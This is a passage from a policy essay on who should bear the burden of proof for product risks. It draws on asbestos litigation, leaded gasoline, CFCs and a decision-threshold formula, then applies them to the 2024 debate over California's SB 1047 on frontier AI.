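The ruling left companies free to sell asbestos. Judge Wisdom accepted that insulation might be useful enough to justify its risks, but he faulted the companies for failing to warn workers, who had the right to decide whether to take those risks. Borel had testified, "If I had known I would have gotten out of it." Johns-Manville had put a caution on its packages in 1964, and two other companies did so in 1966. The labels said that inhaling excessive quantities over long periods "may be harmful" and advised users to avoid breathing the dust. The court called that advice "black humor", because insulators could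 not avoid the dust, and noted that the labels did not mention cancer or death.

In 1981 the Fifth Circuit held that *Borel* did not make all asbestos products unreasonably dangerous as a matter of law, so defendants in later cases could still dispute the danger of a particular product.

### Whose fibers did the damage

Proving causation in an asbestos case takes two steps. The first is to show that asbestos caused the illness. Mesothelioma has almost no other known cause, so this step was fairly easy for workers who had it. Lung cancer has many causes, so the evidence comes from comparing groups. The insulation workers Selikoff studied died of cancer of the lung or its lining at nearly seven times the national rate. About 85 percent of those deaths were therefore beyond the number expected, so asbestos had probably contributed to any one of them. If the risk had less than doubled, most of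 the deaths would have happened anyway, and an individual family would usually lose on the balance of probabilities. For this reason, some American courts have used a doubled risk as their dividing line.

The second step was to show whose asbestos had injured Borel. He had used many companies' products at many sites over 33 years. Fibers stay in the lung and go on scarring it for decades, and each exposure can add to the damage, so no doctor could say which company's dust had made him ill. If the court had required him to identify the company, each one could have blamed the others, and all of them would have avoided liability.

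Texas once had that rule. In a 1930 case about several companies polluting a bayou, a court held that each was liable only for its own share of the damage. A plaintiff who couldn't prove the shares got nothing, even if they were hard to work out. The state's supreme court abandoned the rule in 1952, after two pipelines had spilled oil and salt water onto the same land. The Fifth Circuit applied the newer rule to asbestos. Once Borel's side had shown that each company caused some of the harm, the burden of proof shifted to the companies to show how much each had caused. They couldn't, so each was liable for the whole amount.

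The court also accepted circumstantial evidence that each company had caused some harm. It was enough that Borel had asbestosis, that he had often used every company's products, and that each exposure can do additional damage. Two of the companies objected that he was first exposed to their products after 1962 and after 1966, too late to have caused a disease that takes 15 years or more to appear. The court replied that the later dust could have worsened or accelerated it. This was hard on a company that had supplied products for perhaps three of the 33 years, but the opposite rule would have made his widow bear the loss because too many companies had exposed him. The court relaxed the proof only on how to divide the harm, so Borel still had to show that asbestos had made him ill and that he had used each company's product.

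Filing deadlines were another obstacle. Texas allowed two years to sue, and the companies argued that this period began when Borel was first injured, decades before he knew about it. The court ruled that it began when he discovered the disease. The court was following a 1949 Supreme Court decision about a locomotive fireman with silicosis, whose right to sue would otherwise have expired before he had symptoms. According to RAND's 2005 study *Asbestos Litigation*, many state courts at first counted from the worker's first exposure. Legislatures later changed that rule.

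### What the lawsuits cost and who got the money

At first, few law firms would risk suing an asbestos company, because each claim needed medical experts and a reconstruction of the worker's career. By the mid-1980s, firms near shipyards and petrochemical plants had learned to file claims in large groups, screening workers by the hundred at or near their workplaces. The companies often settled a whole group, weak claims included, to save legal costs and avoid the risk of a large verdict.

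RAND's best estimates were that about 730,000 people had filed asbestos claims by the end of 2002, and that companies and their insurers had spent about $70 billion on them. The researchers pieced these totals together, partly from confidential company records, because there is no national register of claims.

| Where the money went | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants' and insurers' legal costs | $21 billion | 31% |
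| Claimants' lawyers and other legal costs | $19 billion | 27% |
| Claimants | $30 billion | 42% |

The claimants' share averages roughly $41,000 each, but that figure combines people dying of mesothelioma with people who felt well. By the late 1990s, more than 90 percent of new claims were for conditions other than cancer, and most of those claimants seemed to have no disability yet. They sued early partly because, in most states, a worker whose X-ray showed scarring had to sue soon or lose the right to. Under the traditional rule he could also sue only once, even if he developed cancer later. Some courts responded by letting people register a claim and wait, and many states came to allow a second suit for cancer.

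### The Manville bankruptcy

Johns-Manville, the largest producer of asbestos products, filed for bankruptcy in August 1982. It could still pay its bills, but as the bankruptcy judge noted, it filed because it expected massive claims in the future. Under the reorganization plan, it gave a trust more than $3 billion in assets, including 80 percent of its stock. People with asbestos diseases could then claim only from the trust, and the company could stay in business.

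The planners expected 50,000 to 100,000 future claims, and the trust started paying in full in 1988. Within two years it had paid out so much that a judge stopped all but the most urgent payments. In 1995 the trust began paying again, at 10 percent of each claim's value. A new surge of claims forced it to cut payments to 5 percent in 2001, when its consultants were predicting at least 1.5 million more claims. The trust later protected the most seriously ill from further cuts by paying the others less.

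Congress nevertheless wrote the Manville arrangement into the bankruptcy code. It appealed to companies because it could bind people who had not yet fallen ill. Companies had tried to do the same through class-action settlements, but the Supreme Court rejected two of those, in 1997 and 1999. According to GAO's *Asbestos Injury Compensation* (2011), about 100 companies had by then gone bankrupt at least partly because of asbestos, and 60 trusts had been set up with about $37 billion. Bloomberg Law's *GAO Report Examines Role, Administration Of Asbestos Personal Injury Trusts* (2011) puts payments through 2010 at $17.5 billion on about 3.3 million claims, or around $5,300 per claim, though one person can claim from several trusts.

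Some companies tried to shield their assets from asbestos claims. Raymark, the successor to Sumner Simpson's brake-lining company, created a new subsidiary in 1986. After a series of transactions, the subsidiary had Raymark's two remaining profitable divisions and none of its asbestos debts. Courts held the new company responsible anyway, but it contested this until 1998.

As the main producers went bankrupt, lawyers turned to companies less involved with asbestos. At least 8,400 companies had been sued by 2002, in nearly every branch of American industry. RAND pointed out that this weakens deterrence, because managers who think lawsuits have little to do with their own conduct have no reason to change it.

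### What cut American asbestos use

The US Geological Survey (USGS), which tracks the country's use of minerals, has figures for more than a century.

| Date | US asbestos use (metric tons a year) |
|---|---|
| 1920 | 153,000 |
| 1950 | 660,000 |
| 1973 | 803,000 |
| Early 1980s | less than 270,000 |
| 2010 | 820 |
| 2018–2024 | 500 or less |

USGS (2025) attributes the fall in asbestos use to "health and liability issues", which led manufacturers to use substitutes. The agency doesn't say which mattered more, and the dates only partly separate their effects.

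The EPA's 1989 ban can't have been the main cause of the decline in asbestos use, because companies had already abandoned most uses by then and the Fifth Circuit soon overturned most of the ban. No general ban was in force in 2010, when use was down to a thousandth of its peak. Other rules probably did more to reduce use. OSHA set its first limit on asbestos dust in 1971, and the EPA banned most spraying of asbestos insulation in 1973, the year use peaked. OSHA tightened its limits in the 1980s, which made asbestos more expensive to work with.

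Publicity alone was slow to reduce asbestos use. Selikoff published his findings in 1964, but American use did not peak until 1973. EARTH Magazine's *Mineral Resource of the Month* reports that American consumption then fell a thousandfold, while world consumption only halved. The world still used an estimated 930,000 tons in 2025, according to USGS's *Asbestos* (2026). Manufacturers in Russia and China could read the same medical journals, so something besides medical knowledge contributed to the steeper American decline.

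Lawsuits are a plausible explanation for the fall in asbestos use, but probably not for the first part of it. The court decided *Borel* in September 1973, and most of the drop came before the mass filings of the mid-1980s. Workplace rules, growing alarm about cancer and two recessions that hit construction probably account for much of that drop, though fear of lawsuits may have helped. After Manville's bankruptcy, no company could treat the lawsuits as a minor expense, and liability is the best explanation for why manufacturers kept leaving a market that the government had not closed. Lawsuits were not the only way to cut asbestos use, since European countries did so by banning it.

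### Can lawsuits replace proof before sale?

Lawsuits compensated some victims and forced companies to hand over internal records, which is how the Simpson letters came out. Regulators had failed to do either. Lawsuits also did not depend on an agency winning an argument about costs. The Fifth Circuit upheld the Borel verdict and rejected the EPA's ban 18 years later, but the Borel jury only had to decide whether six companies should have warned one man, while the EPA had to justify closing a national market.

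Borel first handled asbestos in 1936, and his widow won on appeal 37 years later. Such a long delay weakens a company's incentive to be careful. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, a payment due in 30 years counts for only about 6 percent of its size, and the managers who made the decision will usually have retired by then.

Liability can also discourage companies from looking for hazards. *Borel* was meant to prevent this by holding a company responsible for what it should have known, but the duty to test is easiest to enforce when others have already done the testing. An expert told the *Borel* jury that "dozens and dozens" of articles on asbestos had appeared before 1935. When nobody has studied a hazard, the injured person has to prove what a test that was never run would have shown. If the company does run the test and finds something, its report becomes the plaintiff's best evidence.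 A company can reduce its liability by finding a hazard early and warning people, but one that isn't sure what it would find may still think it safer not to look.

The Manville trust shows the most basic limit of liability. A company can't lose more than it owns, so any harm beyond that costs it nothing. The same would be true of an AI developer whose system did more damage than the company was worth. Requiring insurance can raise the limit, but only to the amount insurers are willing to cover.

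Lawsuits had a different weakness in the case of leaded gasoline. Nearly every American child absorbed lead from exhaust, and also from food, old paint and dust. A child who had lost four or five IQ points usually still scored within the normal range, and no test could distinguish that loss from ordinary variation between children. Even a parent who could prove the loss would have had to separate the lead in gasoline from the lead in paint. Asbestos victims could point to a diagnosed disease and a working life spent with particular products, but hardly anyone harmed by leaded gasoline could do either.

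Even if the federal task force's 1975 forecast for CFCs had come true, ozone loss would have caused the disease in only about 12 percent of skin-cancer patients, and no patient could have shown that they belonged to that group. That alone would have defeated each patient's claim on the balance of probabilities, although ozone loss would have caused tens of thousands of extra cancers every year.

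## Weighing acting too late against acting needlessly

A regulator who demands strong evidence of harm will restrict some products too late, and one who acts on weak evidence will restrict some needlessly. No standard of proof prevents both mistakes. Bradford Hill advised setting the standard according to the consequences of being wrong, and regulators can do this numerically with a short formula.

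### A threshold for acting

Call the probability that a product is harmful *p*. If it is harmful and stays on sale, people lose *L*, meaning the harm it does minus the value they get from it. If it is harmless and the government restricts it, people lose *C*, the value of what they had to do without. On average, leaving the product on sale costs *p* × *L*, and restricting it costs (1 − *p*) × *C*. Restricting it is the better choice when *pL* is larger than (1 − *p*)*C*, which works out to

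*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

If *L* is nine times *C*, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10 percent. Suppose *C* is $1 billion and the product has a 15 percent chance of being harmful. The expected cost is $1.35 billion if it stays on sale and $0.85 billion if it is restricted. At 5 percent, the figures are $0.45 billion and $0.95 billion, so the product should stay on sale.

The usual legal standards fit this formula. The balance of probabilities is right when the two mistakes are equally bad. Requiring 90 percent certainty makes sense when a needless restriction would be nine times as bad as a late one. Kehoe's demand for an actual hazard puts the threshold close to 100 percent, which would suit only an extremely valuable product that could do little harm. When *L* is much larger than *C*, the threshold is roughly *C*/*L*, so doubling the possible harm halves the probability needed. Judge Wright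 said much the same in the *Ethyl* case when he called the required risk inversely proportional to the harm.

### When nobody can agree on the probability

In the three cases, hardly anyone could have given an estimate of the probability of harm, *p*, that the other side would accept. Suppose regulation is justified when *p* is above 10 percent, and competent experts give estimates between 2 and 40 percent. The regulator can't show that *p* is above 10 percent, so under a proof-of-harm rule the product stays on sale. The maker can't show that *p* is below 10 percent either, so under a proof-of-safety rule the product stays off the market. The evidence is the same under both rules, so the burden of proof alone decides the outcome.

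If every estimate falls on the same side of the threshold, the burden of proof makes no difference. With *L* at 99 times *C*, the threshold would be 1 percent, and even the expert who said 2 percent should favor a restriction. The burden matters most when estimates fall on both sides of the threshold, where assigning it means deciding in advance which mistake to risk.

People also disagree about *L* and *C*, and whoever supplies those figures can move the threshold. If the true *L* is 90 times *C*, the threshold is about 1 percent. A company that persuades the regulator that its product is ten times as valuable as it is raises the threshold to 10 percent, without saying anything about safety. The CFC industry's forecast of job losses also favored a higher threshold, though giving up CFC spray cans turned out to cost little.

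### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats the choice as final, but a regulator can later lift a restriction or impose one. Suppose a product has a 20 percent chance of being harmful, with *C* at $1 billion and *L* at $9 billion, both spread evenly over 30 years. A five-year study would show whether it is harmful.

| Policy | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Leave on sale for all 30 years | $1.8 billion |
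| Restrict for all 30 years | $0.8 billion |
| Leave on sale during the study, then decide | $0.3 billion |
| Restrict during the study, then decide | $0.13 billion |

Either policy that includes the study is much better than either permanent policy, as long as the study costs less than a few hundred million dollars and somebody carries it out. The 1926 committee recommended leaving leaded gasoline on sale while research continued. When the seller took over the research, the result was closer to permanent sale.

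The example assumes that harm stops when sales stop, which was not true of CFCs. If five years of sales did half of the total damage instead of a sixth, leaving the product on sale during the study would cost $0.9 billion, and the threshold for an interim restriction would fall from 10 percent to below 4. Restrictions can also be hard to undo. If, under the original assumption about harm, a five-year ban permanently ended production of a harmless product because the factories closed and the engineers left, restricting it during the study would cost the full $0.8 billion, and leaving it on sale would be better.

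Waiting is useful only if regulators learn something in the meantime. Each year of leaded gasoline sales made it harder to determine whether the product was harmful, while Henderson's proposed experiment in a limited number of garages would have produced evidence and risked only a small part of the harm.

The formula also doesn't determine who should do the learning. The maker can usually do it most cheaply because it has the product, the production figures and the chemists. That justifies making the maker pay for tests, but the Kettering Laboratory showed why it doesn't justify letting the maker run them alone. Testing costs can also keep harmless products off the market. If a test costs $500,000 and a new chemical would earn its maker $300,000, the maker will drop it whether or not it is dangerous.

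Regulators can sometimes learn cheaply. The EPA reviewed 15 of its own economic analyses and estimated that they cost about $10 million in total. The largest gain it found, $6.7 billion, came from the recommendation to take lead out of gasoline.

### What the EPA expected from cutting lead

That recommendation grew out of the agency's work on the limits for 1985 and 1986. Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues (1985), in *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline*, estimated the cost with an Energy Department computer model that finds the cheapest way for refineries to make a given mix of products. They ran the model with the old limit and again with the new one, and counted the difference as the cost of the rule. For the benefits they added up several kinds of savings. These are their figures for 1986, in 1983 dollars:

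| Item | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Children's medical care and schooling | 600 |
| Blood pressure in adult men | 5,897 |
| Other exhaust pollutants | 222 |
| Vehicle maintenance | 914 |
| Fuel economy | 187 |
| Total benefits | 7,821 |
| Refining cost | 608 |
| Net benefit | 7,213 |
| Net benefit without blood pressure | 1,316 |

The estimated benefit to children was almost certainly too low. The economists expected the rule to keep 172,000 children below 25 micrograms of lead per deciliter of blood, the level at which doctors were advised to follow up. They counted savings of $900 per child in medical care and $2,600 in extra teaching, or about $600 million in total. They left out damage that treatment and teaching could not repair, and any benefit to children already below 25 micrograms, though later research found harm below 10.

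The largest benefit was also the least certain. Two new studies had linked lead to blood pressure, and the economists combined them with older research on blood pressure and heart disease. They predicted 5,160 fewer deaths in 1986 among white men aged 40 to 59 and valued each death avoided at $1 million, near the low end of the agency's range. They left out women, other age groups and, for deaths, other races, so the total could have been too low even if the link was weaker than it looked. The EPA did not rely on the blood pressure results for the rule because outside scientists had not had time to review them. Instead, it asked for comments on the results when it announced the limits.

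Lead corrodes spark plugs and exhaust systems, and the economists estimated that cutting it would save drivers about $17 a year on a car driven 10,000 miles. Maintenance and fuel savings together came to $1.1 billion, against a refining cost of $608 million. If those estimates are right, *C* was negative, and cutting lead would have paid for itself even if lead had been harmless, so nobody needed to prove harm.

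The estimate could be right even though some drivers kept buying leaded gasoline, because the saving from avoiding lead was small and hard to notice, while every station posted the higher price of unleaded. About 15 percent of the vehicles that needed unleaded fuel were running on leaded, which wrecked their catalytic converters. The estimate is also for refineries in 1985, after a decade of making unleaded gasoline, so it is weak evidence about *C* in 1925.

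Schwartz (1994) thought the analysis had neutralized the argument about cost, so the two sides were left arguing about timing. He contrasted leaded gasoline with leaded paint in housing, where the housing department had made little progress on a rule that would cost billions.

### How much harm leaded gasoline did

The EPA looked ahead, while researchers have since tried to estimate the damage already done. McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, concluded that Americans alive in 2015 had lost about 824 million IQ points to childhood lead exposure, an average of 2.6 each. People born between 1966 and 1970 had lost the most, an average of 5.9 points.

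They started from government surveys that measured lead in the blood of 11,616 young children between 1976 and 2016. No national measurements exist from before 1976, so they estimated levels back to 1940 using the relationship between blood lead and gasoline sales from 1976 to 1993. Then they sorted each year's children into seven bands of blood lead, assigned each band an average IQ loss and multiplied it by the number of people in that band.

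The IQ loss for each blood-lead band comes from a pooled study by Bruce Lanphear's team. *Low-Level Environmental Lead Exposure and Children's Intellectual Function* estimated that a rise in blood lead from 2.4 to 30 micrograms per deciliter lowers IQ by 6.9 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.2 to 9.4. Scaling the total loss by that interval gives a rough range of 500 million to 1.1 billion IQ points. That range is much wider than the margins of error in the 2022 paper, which cover only uncertainty about how many people were in each band.

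The total also includes lead from paint, pipes and food cans. Schwartz and colleagues put gasoline's share of blood lead in the 1970s at about half, but removing half of the lead would not have restored half of the lost points, because the first few micrograms do the most damage. In the pooled study, a child with 20 micrograms has lost only 1.9 points more than one with 10. For someone born in the late 1960s, removing gasoline lead might therefore have recovered about a third of the 5.9 lost points. That is still a very large loss across the nearly 21 million people from those five birth years.

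Duke Today's *20th Century Lead Exposure Damaged American Mental Health* (2024) reports that the same researchers later applied the method to mental illness, so the mental illness estimate has the same weakness for the years before 1976.

Racing cars were exempt from the ban on leaded fuel, but in 2007 two American racing organizations, NASCAR and ARCA, switched to unleaded. In *The social cost of leaded gasoline*, Hollingsworth and Rudik (2020) compared places before and after the switch, which let them study lead's effects without reconstructing old blood levels. They found that leaded races had raised the lead in the air, the share of children with elevated blood lead, and deaths among the elderly. Other factors are much less likely to explain a sudden change like this than to explain a slow national trend. They valued the avoided deaths at $2.2 billion a year. The published version, *The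 Effect of Leaded Gasoline on Elderly Mortality* (2021), puts the damage at more than $1,100 for each gram of lead added to gasoline. Ohio State University's *Study from Ohio State reveals social cost of leaded gasoline* (2025) describes a follow-up that used the same switch to link lead exposure with lower achievement in elementary school.

But the figure per gram can't be applied to the leaded era. Gasoline in 1970 contained about two grams of lead a gallon. At $1,100 a gram, a car that burned 700 gallons a year would have done about $1.5 million of damage annually, which is impossible for the average car. The racing estimate measures a small increase on top of low modern levels, where each extra gram may do unusually great harm, and it depends on the dollar value assigned to a life.

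### The ozone layer that treaties saved

Scientists can't observe a world in which CFC production kept growing, so they simulate this "world avoided". In 2009 a NASA team led by Paul Newman ran a climate model in which production grew by 3 percent a year without a treaty to limit it. In the simulation, about two-thirds of the ozone present worldwide in 1980 was gone by 2065. The model's chemistry is well tested against the real atmosphere, but nobody has been able to test it at such high chlorine levels.

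The 3 percent growth is the weaker assumption, because with ozone falling that fast, some government would surely have acted before 2065. The simulation compares the treaty with never acting at all, and the loss from acting ten or twenty years later would have been smaller. *L* in the formula should therefore include only the harm done before the regulator would otherwise have noticed and stopped it.

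The European Environment Agency cites a United Nations estimate that action since 1987 will avoid 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts. These estimates combine the ozone forecast with rates of disease at different levels of ultraviolet light, so they carry the uncertainty of both, and they depend on how much people will cover up in the sun. CFCs also trap heat, and the agency estimates that cutting them avoided the equivalent of 215 billion tons of carbon dioxide over two decades, worth about €2.15 trillion at €10 a ton. The Montreal Protocol was not written to provide this benefit.

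### Deaths from asbestos

The World Health Organization attributes more than 200,000 deaths a year to asbestos exposure at work, based on data for 2019. Researchers can't get this number from death certificates, because most of the deaths are from lung cancer, which has other causes. They use deaths from mesothelioma to infer how heavily a population was exposed, then calculate how many of its lung cancers that exposure would cause. An error in the second step can change the total by tens of thousands.

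These deaths come mostly from exposure decades ago, so a ban today would not prevent most of them. Gee (2012), in *Late Lessons from Early Warnings about Environment & Health Hazards*, quotes a 1999 estimate of what an earlier ban would have achieved in the Netherlands, which banned asbestos in 1993. By that estimate, a ban in 1965, the year after Selikoff's study of insulation workers, would have prevented 34,000 of the 56,000 deaths expected between 1969 and 2030 and saved 41 billion of 61 billion guilders in costs. More than half of that period was still to come in 1999, so much of the estimate was a forecast. It also leaves out what builders would have paid to do without asbestos in 1965, which is the *C* that a Dutch minister would have had to weigh.

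### Harm from the replacements

A ban on one product usually increases the use of another, and any harm from the replacement raises *C* and lowers *L*. The Fifth Circuit emphasized this when it considered substitutes for asbestos pipe and brakes. The European Environment Agency lists MTBE, which partly replaced lead in gasoline, and hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which partly replaced CFCs, among the substitutes that needed more care.

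MTBE dissolves easily in water and makes it taste of turpentine at a few parts per billion, so a leak that would once have stayed near a filling station could ruin a city's wells. Santa Monica, in California, lost about half its water supply in 1996. Whether MTBE causes cancer in people is still unsettled, and much of the damage was the cost of cleaning up or replacing water. Not all of the damage should be blamed on the removal of lead, because MTBE use grew fastest after 1990, when Congress required more oxygen in gasoline to reduce smog. Cleanup would have had to cost more than $1 billion a year to cancel out the benefits of cutting lead, even by the EPA's narrower estimate, which leaves out the benefits of lower blood pressure.

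HFCs contain no chlorine and don't destroy ozone, but they are strong greenhouse gases. Over a century, a ton of HFC-134a, the usual replacement in car air conditioners, warms the climate more than a thousand times as much as a ton of carbon dioxide, though far less than a ton of the CFC it replaced. In 2016, governments meeting in Kigali, Rwanda, amended the treaty that had phased out CFCs, agreeing to cut HFCs by more than 80 percent over the following decades. The CFC ban had created a smaller risk than the one it addressed, and governments could use the same treaty to reduce it.

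### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Governments restricted lead, CFCs and asbestos too late. Critics of precaution reply that governments often restrict things needlessly, and several have published lists of examples. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, collected 88 of these examples and judged four to be genuine.

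The researchers searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. A few books by critics of regulation supplied most of the cases. A case counted as a regulatory false positive if a government had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence showed with at least "high confidence" (67 to 95 percent) that the risk did not exist. For evidence, they went first to international expert panels, then to national agencies, and to journal articles only when neither had reviewed the case.

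Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, list the verdict on every case. Counting them gives this result:

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Ozone depletion; asbestos in schools |
| The evidence is still undecided | 32 | Mobile phones |
| No government acted | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
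| The remedy would create another risk | 6 | Nitrites in bacon |
| False positive | 4 | Saccharin |

The four cases were a warning label on saccharin, slow approval of food irradiation, the 1976 swine flu vaccinations and a 1971 decision to plant extra corn in case a crop disease returned. Saccharin caused bladder cancer in rats, but scientists later concluded that the mechanism does not operate in people. Irradiation kills bacteria in food, but American regulators withdrew their approval of irradiated bacon in 1968 after finding harm in test animals, and they approved no further uses for years. By 1981 the World Health Organization had judged irradiated food safe to eat.

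The response to swine flu did the most damage. After a new strain infected 12 soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey and one died, President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people were vaccinated, and the epidemic never came. By mid-December doctors had reported 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, six of them fatal, and the rate was several times higher among the vaccinated. More than 4,100 lawsuits followed. One member of the advisory committee had suggested producing the vaccine and storing it until the flu reappeared, but the committee never properly discussed the idea.

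By the formula, though, the swine flu vaccination program looks like a reasonable bet. It was expected to cost $135 million, and the 1957 flu pandemic had killed about 70,000 Americans and cost the country about $7 billion. Even ignoring the deaths, the formula favors acting if the chance of an epidemic is above about 2 percent. Allowing for side effects and for cases the program would not prevent might double or triple that threshold. The experts Ford consulted thought an epidemic was at least that likely.

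Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false positives is "misplaced", but their count supports only a narrower claim, that false positives were rare when agencies usually carried the burden of proof. If the right threshold for restricting a product is a 10 percent chance of harm, then nine out of ten products restricted right at that threshold will prove harmless. A regulator who follows the formula should produce many false positives whenever *L* is large, so finding only four may mean that regulators were waiting for strong evidence. Hansen and Tickner partly accept this when they note that agencies have concentrated on avoiding false positives, so the count can't be used to predict how many there would be if makers carried the burden.

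The two conditions also leave out the common complaint that a government overreacted by spending too much on a small but real risk. The EPA's 1989 ban on asbestos shingles could never count as a false positive under this definition, however much it cost for each life saved, because asbestos does cause cancer.

### Cox's objection

The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox attacked the count more directly. In *Regulatory False Positives* (2007), he welcomed the attempt to measure how often precaution goes wrong, but argued that the study called highly uncertain risks "real" when nobody had demonstrated any harm. As he read it, the study treated an association in a survey of patients as a proven cause, and deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values. It assumed that children swallowed contaminated soil, then used that assumption as evidence that dioxin was dangerous. It also counted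 a risk as real because scientists knew of no safe dose, or because a company had contaminated its own product. Cox wrote that even a nonexistent risk could pass as real under such criteria, which might be why the study found so few false positives.

Some entries in the list support him. It counts monosodium glutamate, a flavor enhancer, as a real risk, although the Food and Drug Administration still treats it as generally safe. It also counts acid rain as a real risk because the rain damaged certain high-altitude spruce forests, but the critics had mainly denied that it threatened American forests in general. Hansen and Tickner admit that their categories involve judgment and that other researchers might sort the cases differently. They published all 88 verdicts so that others could check them.

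Setting aside the cases where no government acted or where the dispute was about something else leaves 64, of which four are false positives, 28 are real risks and 32 are undecided. The share of false positives would be about 6 percent if all the undecided cases proved to be real risks and 56 percent if they all proved harmless. Both figures rise if some of the 28 are reclassified as false positives, as Cox would do. The study therefore refutes the claim that the critics' lists consist mostly of proven false alarms, but it leaves the true rate very uncertain, mostly because half the cases are undecided.

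Some false positives are never identified. R. L. Maynard, reviewing the European Environment Agency's first volume of case studies in a medical journal, pointed out that drug companies may abandon many useful compounds after a worrying laboratory test. Nobody can know whether those drugs would have hurt anyone, because nobody ever took them. Mistakes in the other direction are easier to detect, because people eventually fall ill when a harmful product stays on sale.

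### Why these three products

The same difficulty affects the choice of leaded gasoline, CFCs and asbestos as precedents. People remember all three because the warnings proved right. Suppose scientists raise 100 alarms and ten are justified. The next alarm would then have a 10 percent chance of being right, but people who read a history of only three of the ten justified alarms may conclude that the next one is probably justified too.

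The three cases are therefore almost no help in estimating *p* for a new product. They are more useful for *L*, because they show how long a harmful product can stay on sale after the first warning, and how the maker's control of the evidence can lengthen that time. They also provide some evidence about *C*. CFC manufacturers predicted far more disruption than followed, and historians chose that case for reasons other than how easy the gases were to replace. But showing that companies usually exaggerate would take many more cases, including some in which industry forecasts proved accurate.

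To learn how often alarms are justified, researchers would have to list every warning issued in some period, before anyone knew the outcomes, and follow each warning. The 88 cases weren't collected this way, because critics of regulation chose most of them after the dispute. Researchers couldn't do this for industrial chemicals as a whole either, because the EPA ordered tests for so few of them.

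## Whether the three cases are fair precedents for frontier AI

The histories of leaded gasoline, CFCs and asbestos may help a legislator decide who should have to produce evidence about the risks of frontier AI, provided that it resembles the three products in the ways that shaped those disputes. They don't show how likely an AI disaster is. California's lawmakers argued over this burden of proof in 2024, when they passed a bill called SB 1047, and many of the arguments for and against the bill resembled those made about leaded gasoline in 1925.

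### The California bill of 2024

SB 1047 covered AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Developers would have had to test each model for the ability to cause catastrophic harm, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or shut down a power grid, and take reasonable steps to control any such ability they found. No agency would have had to approve a model before release. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) supported the bill as the "bare minimum" for effective regulation and stressed that it had no licensing system.

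The bill was therefore much weaker than the proof-of-safety rule for medicines. In the law review article *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, Lindsey (2026) criticizes it for letting developers assess their own risks without first having to satisfy a regulator. The bill came closer to the duty Judge Wisdom imposed on asbestos makers in *Borel*, to test their products and keep up with the science, but its duty would have applied before anyone was hurt.

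On August 7, 2024, Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, wrote to state senator Scott Wiener, the sponsor of SB 1047, that she saw "little scientific evidence" that advanced models cause mass casualties, but ample evidence of discrimination and misinformation (House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, 2024). Eight days later, she and seven other House Democrats from California urged Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill, which they thought offered "very little public safety benefit" (GovTech, *Congressional Democrats urge veto of California AI bill*). The industry's letter, NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), called the harms "entirely theoretical" because nobody had used such a model to kill large numbers of people.

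That was true, and in 1974 DuPont could also truthfully say that nobody had found any ozone damage. A harm that hasn't happened yet has no victims, so the absence of victims is weak evidence about whether it will happen.

Lofgren's better argument was that nobody yet had standardized tests that a developer could use to determine with confidence whether a model might cause such harm. If she was right, a regulator couldn't show that a model was dangerous and a developer couldn't show that it was safe, so whichever side had the burden of proof would lose. Wiener's reply, *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), pointed to a detailed federal draft on testing and to the developers' own promises to run such tests. He wrote that a legislature that waited for completely clear standards would never pass anything. He also noted that the leading developers OpenAI and Anthropic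 had themselves named weapons capabilities as a potential threat from their models. Ethyl never said anything comparable about the fuel it sold.

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, demanded rules that rest on "empirical evidence and science", which sounds like Kehoe. But he also wrote that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and Kehoe's rule would have required waiting. His main complaint was that the bill covered models based on their size and cost rather than their actual risks, so it would miss smaller models that might be just as dangerous.

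Newsom had a point about coverage. Lindsey cites a projection that the price of 10²⁶ operations would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million by 2029, so a model as large as those the bill covered could soon have cost less than $100 million and escaped it. Legislators had earlier removed a clause that would have covered any model with similar performance. That was a reason to widen the bill, but the veto left every model uncovered. In a statement that the California State Senate posted, Wiener complained that Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough.

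### Thin evidence as a reason to wait or to ask for more

Five days before the veto, 17 researchers argued in general terms that the evidence of risk should meet a high standard before governments adopt "highly committal policy" (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*). This is Bradford Hill's advice to ask for stronger evidence when a mistake would do more harm. They also wanted researchers to measure marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds to what people can already do with a search engine.

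Marginal risk is the right measure of what a restriction would achieve. But it can mislead if regulators ignore existing risks, as Ethyl demanded the EPA do with the lead in food. A model that makes a weapon slightly easier to build may matter more if other tools have already removed most of the obstacles.

Narayanan and Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, went further in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) and challenged the probability estimates behind the most extreme warnings. A forecaster can justify a probability by counting similar past events, as car insurers do, or by calculating from a reliable theory, as scientists partly do for asteroid strikes. There are no similar past events for human extinction through AI and no such theory, so forecasters can only use their judgment, and their judgments differ widely. In a 2022 forecasting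 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 12 percent or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25 percent or less. The median among people with a strong record of forecasting other events was 0.38 percent.

A good track record doesn't show that a forecaster's estimates of rare events are reliable either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who always gives the correct probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1 percent. The second overestimates a one-in-a-million danger ten thousand times, but ordinary scoring rules penalize this so little that it would take many millions of forecasts before the first reliably scored better. They conclude that a government shouldn't restrict people because of such estimates, since it couldn't explain them to those it restricts.

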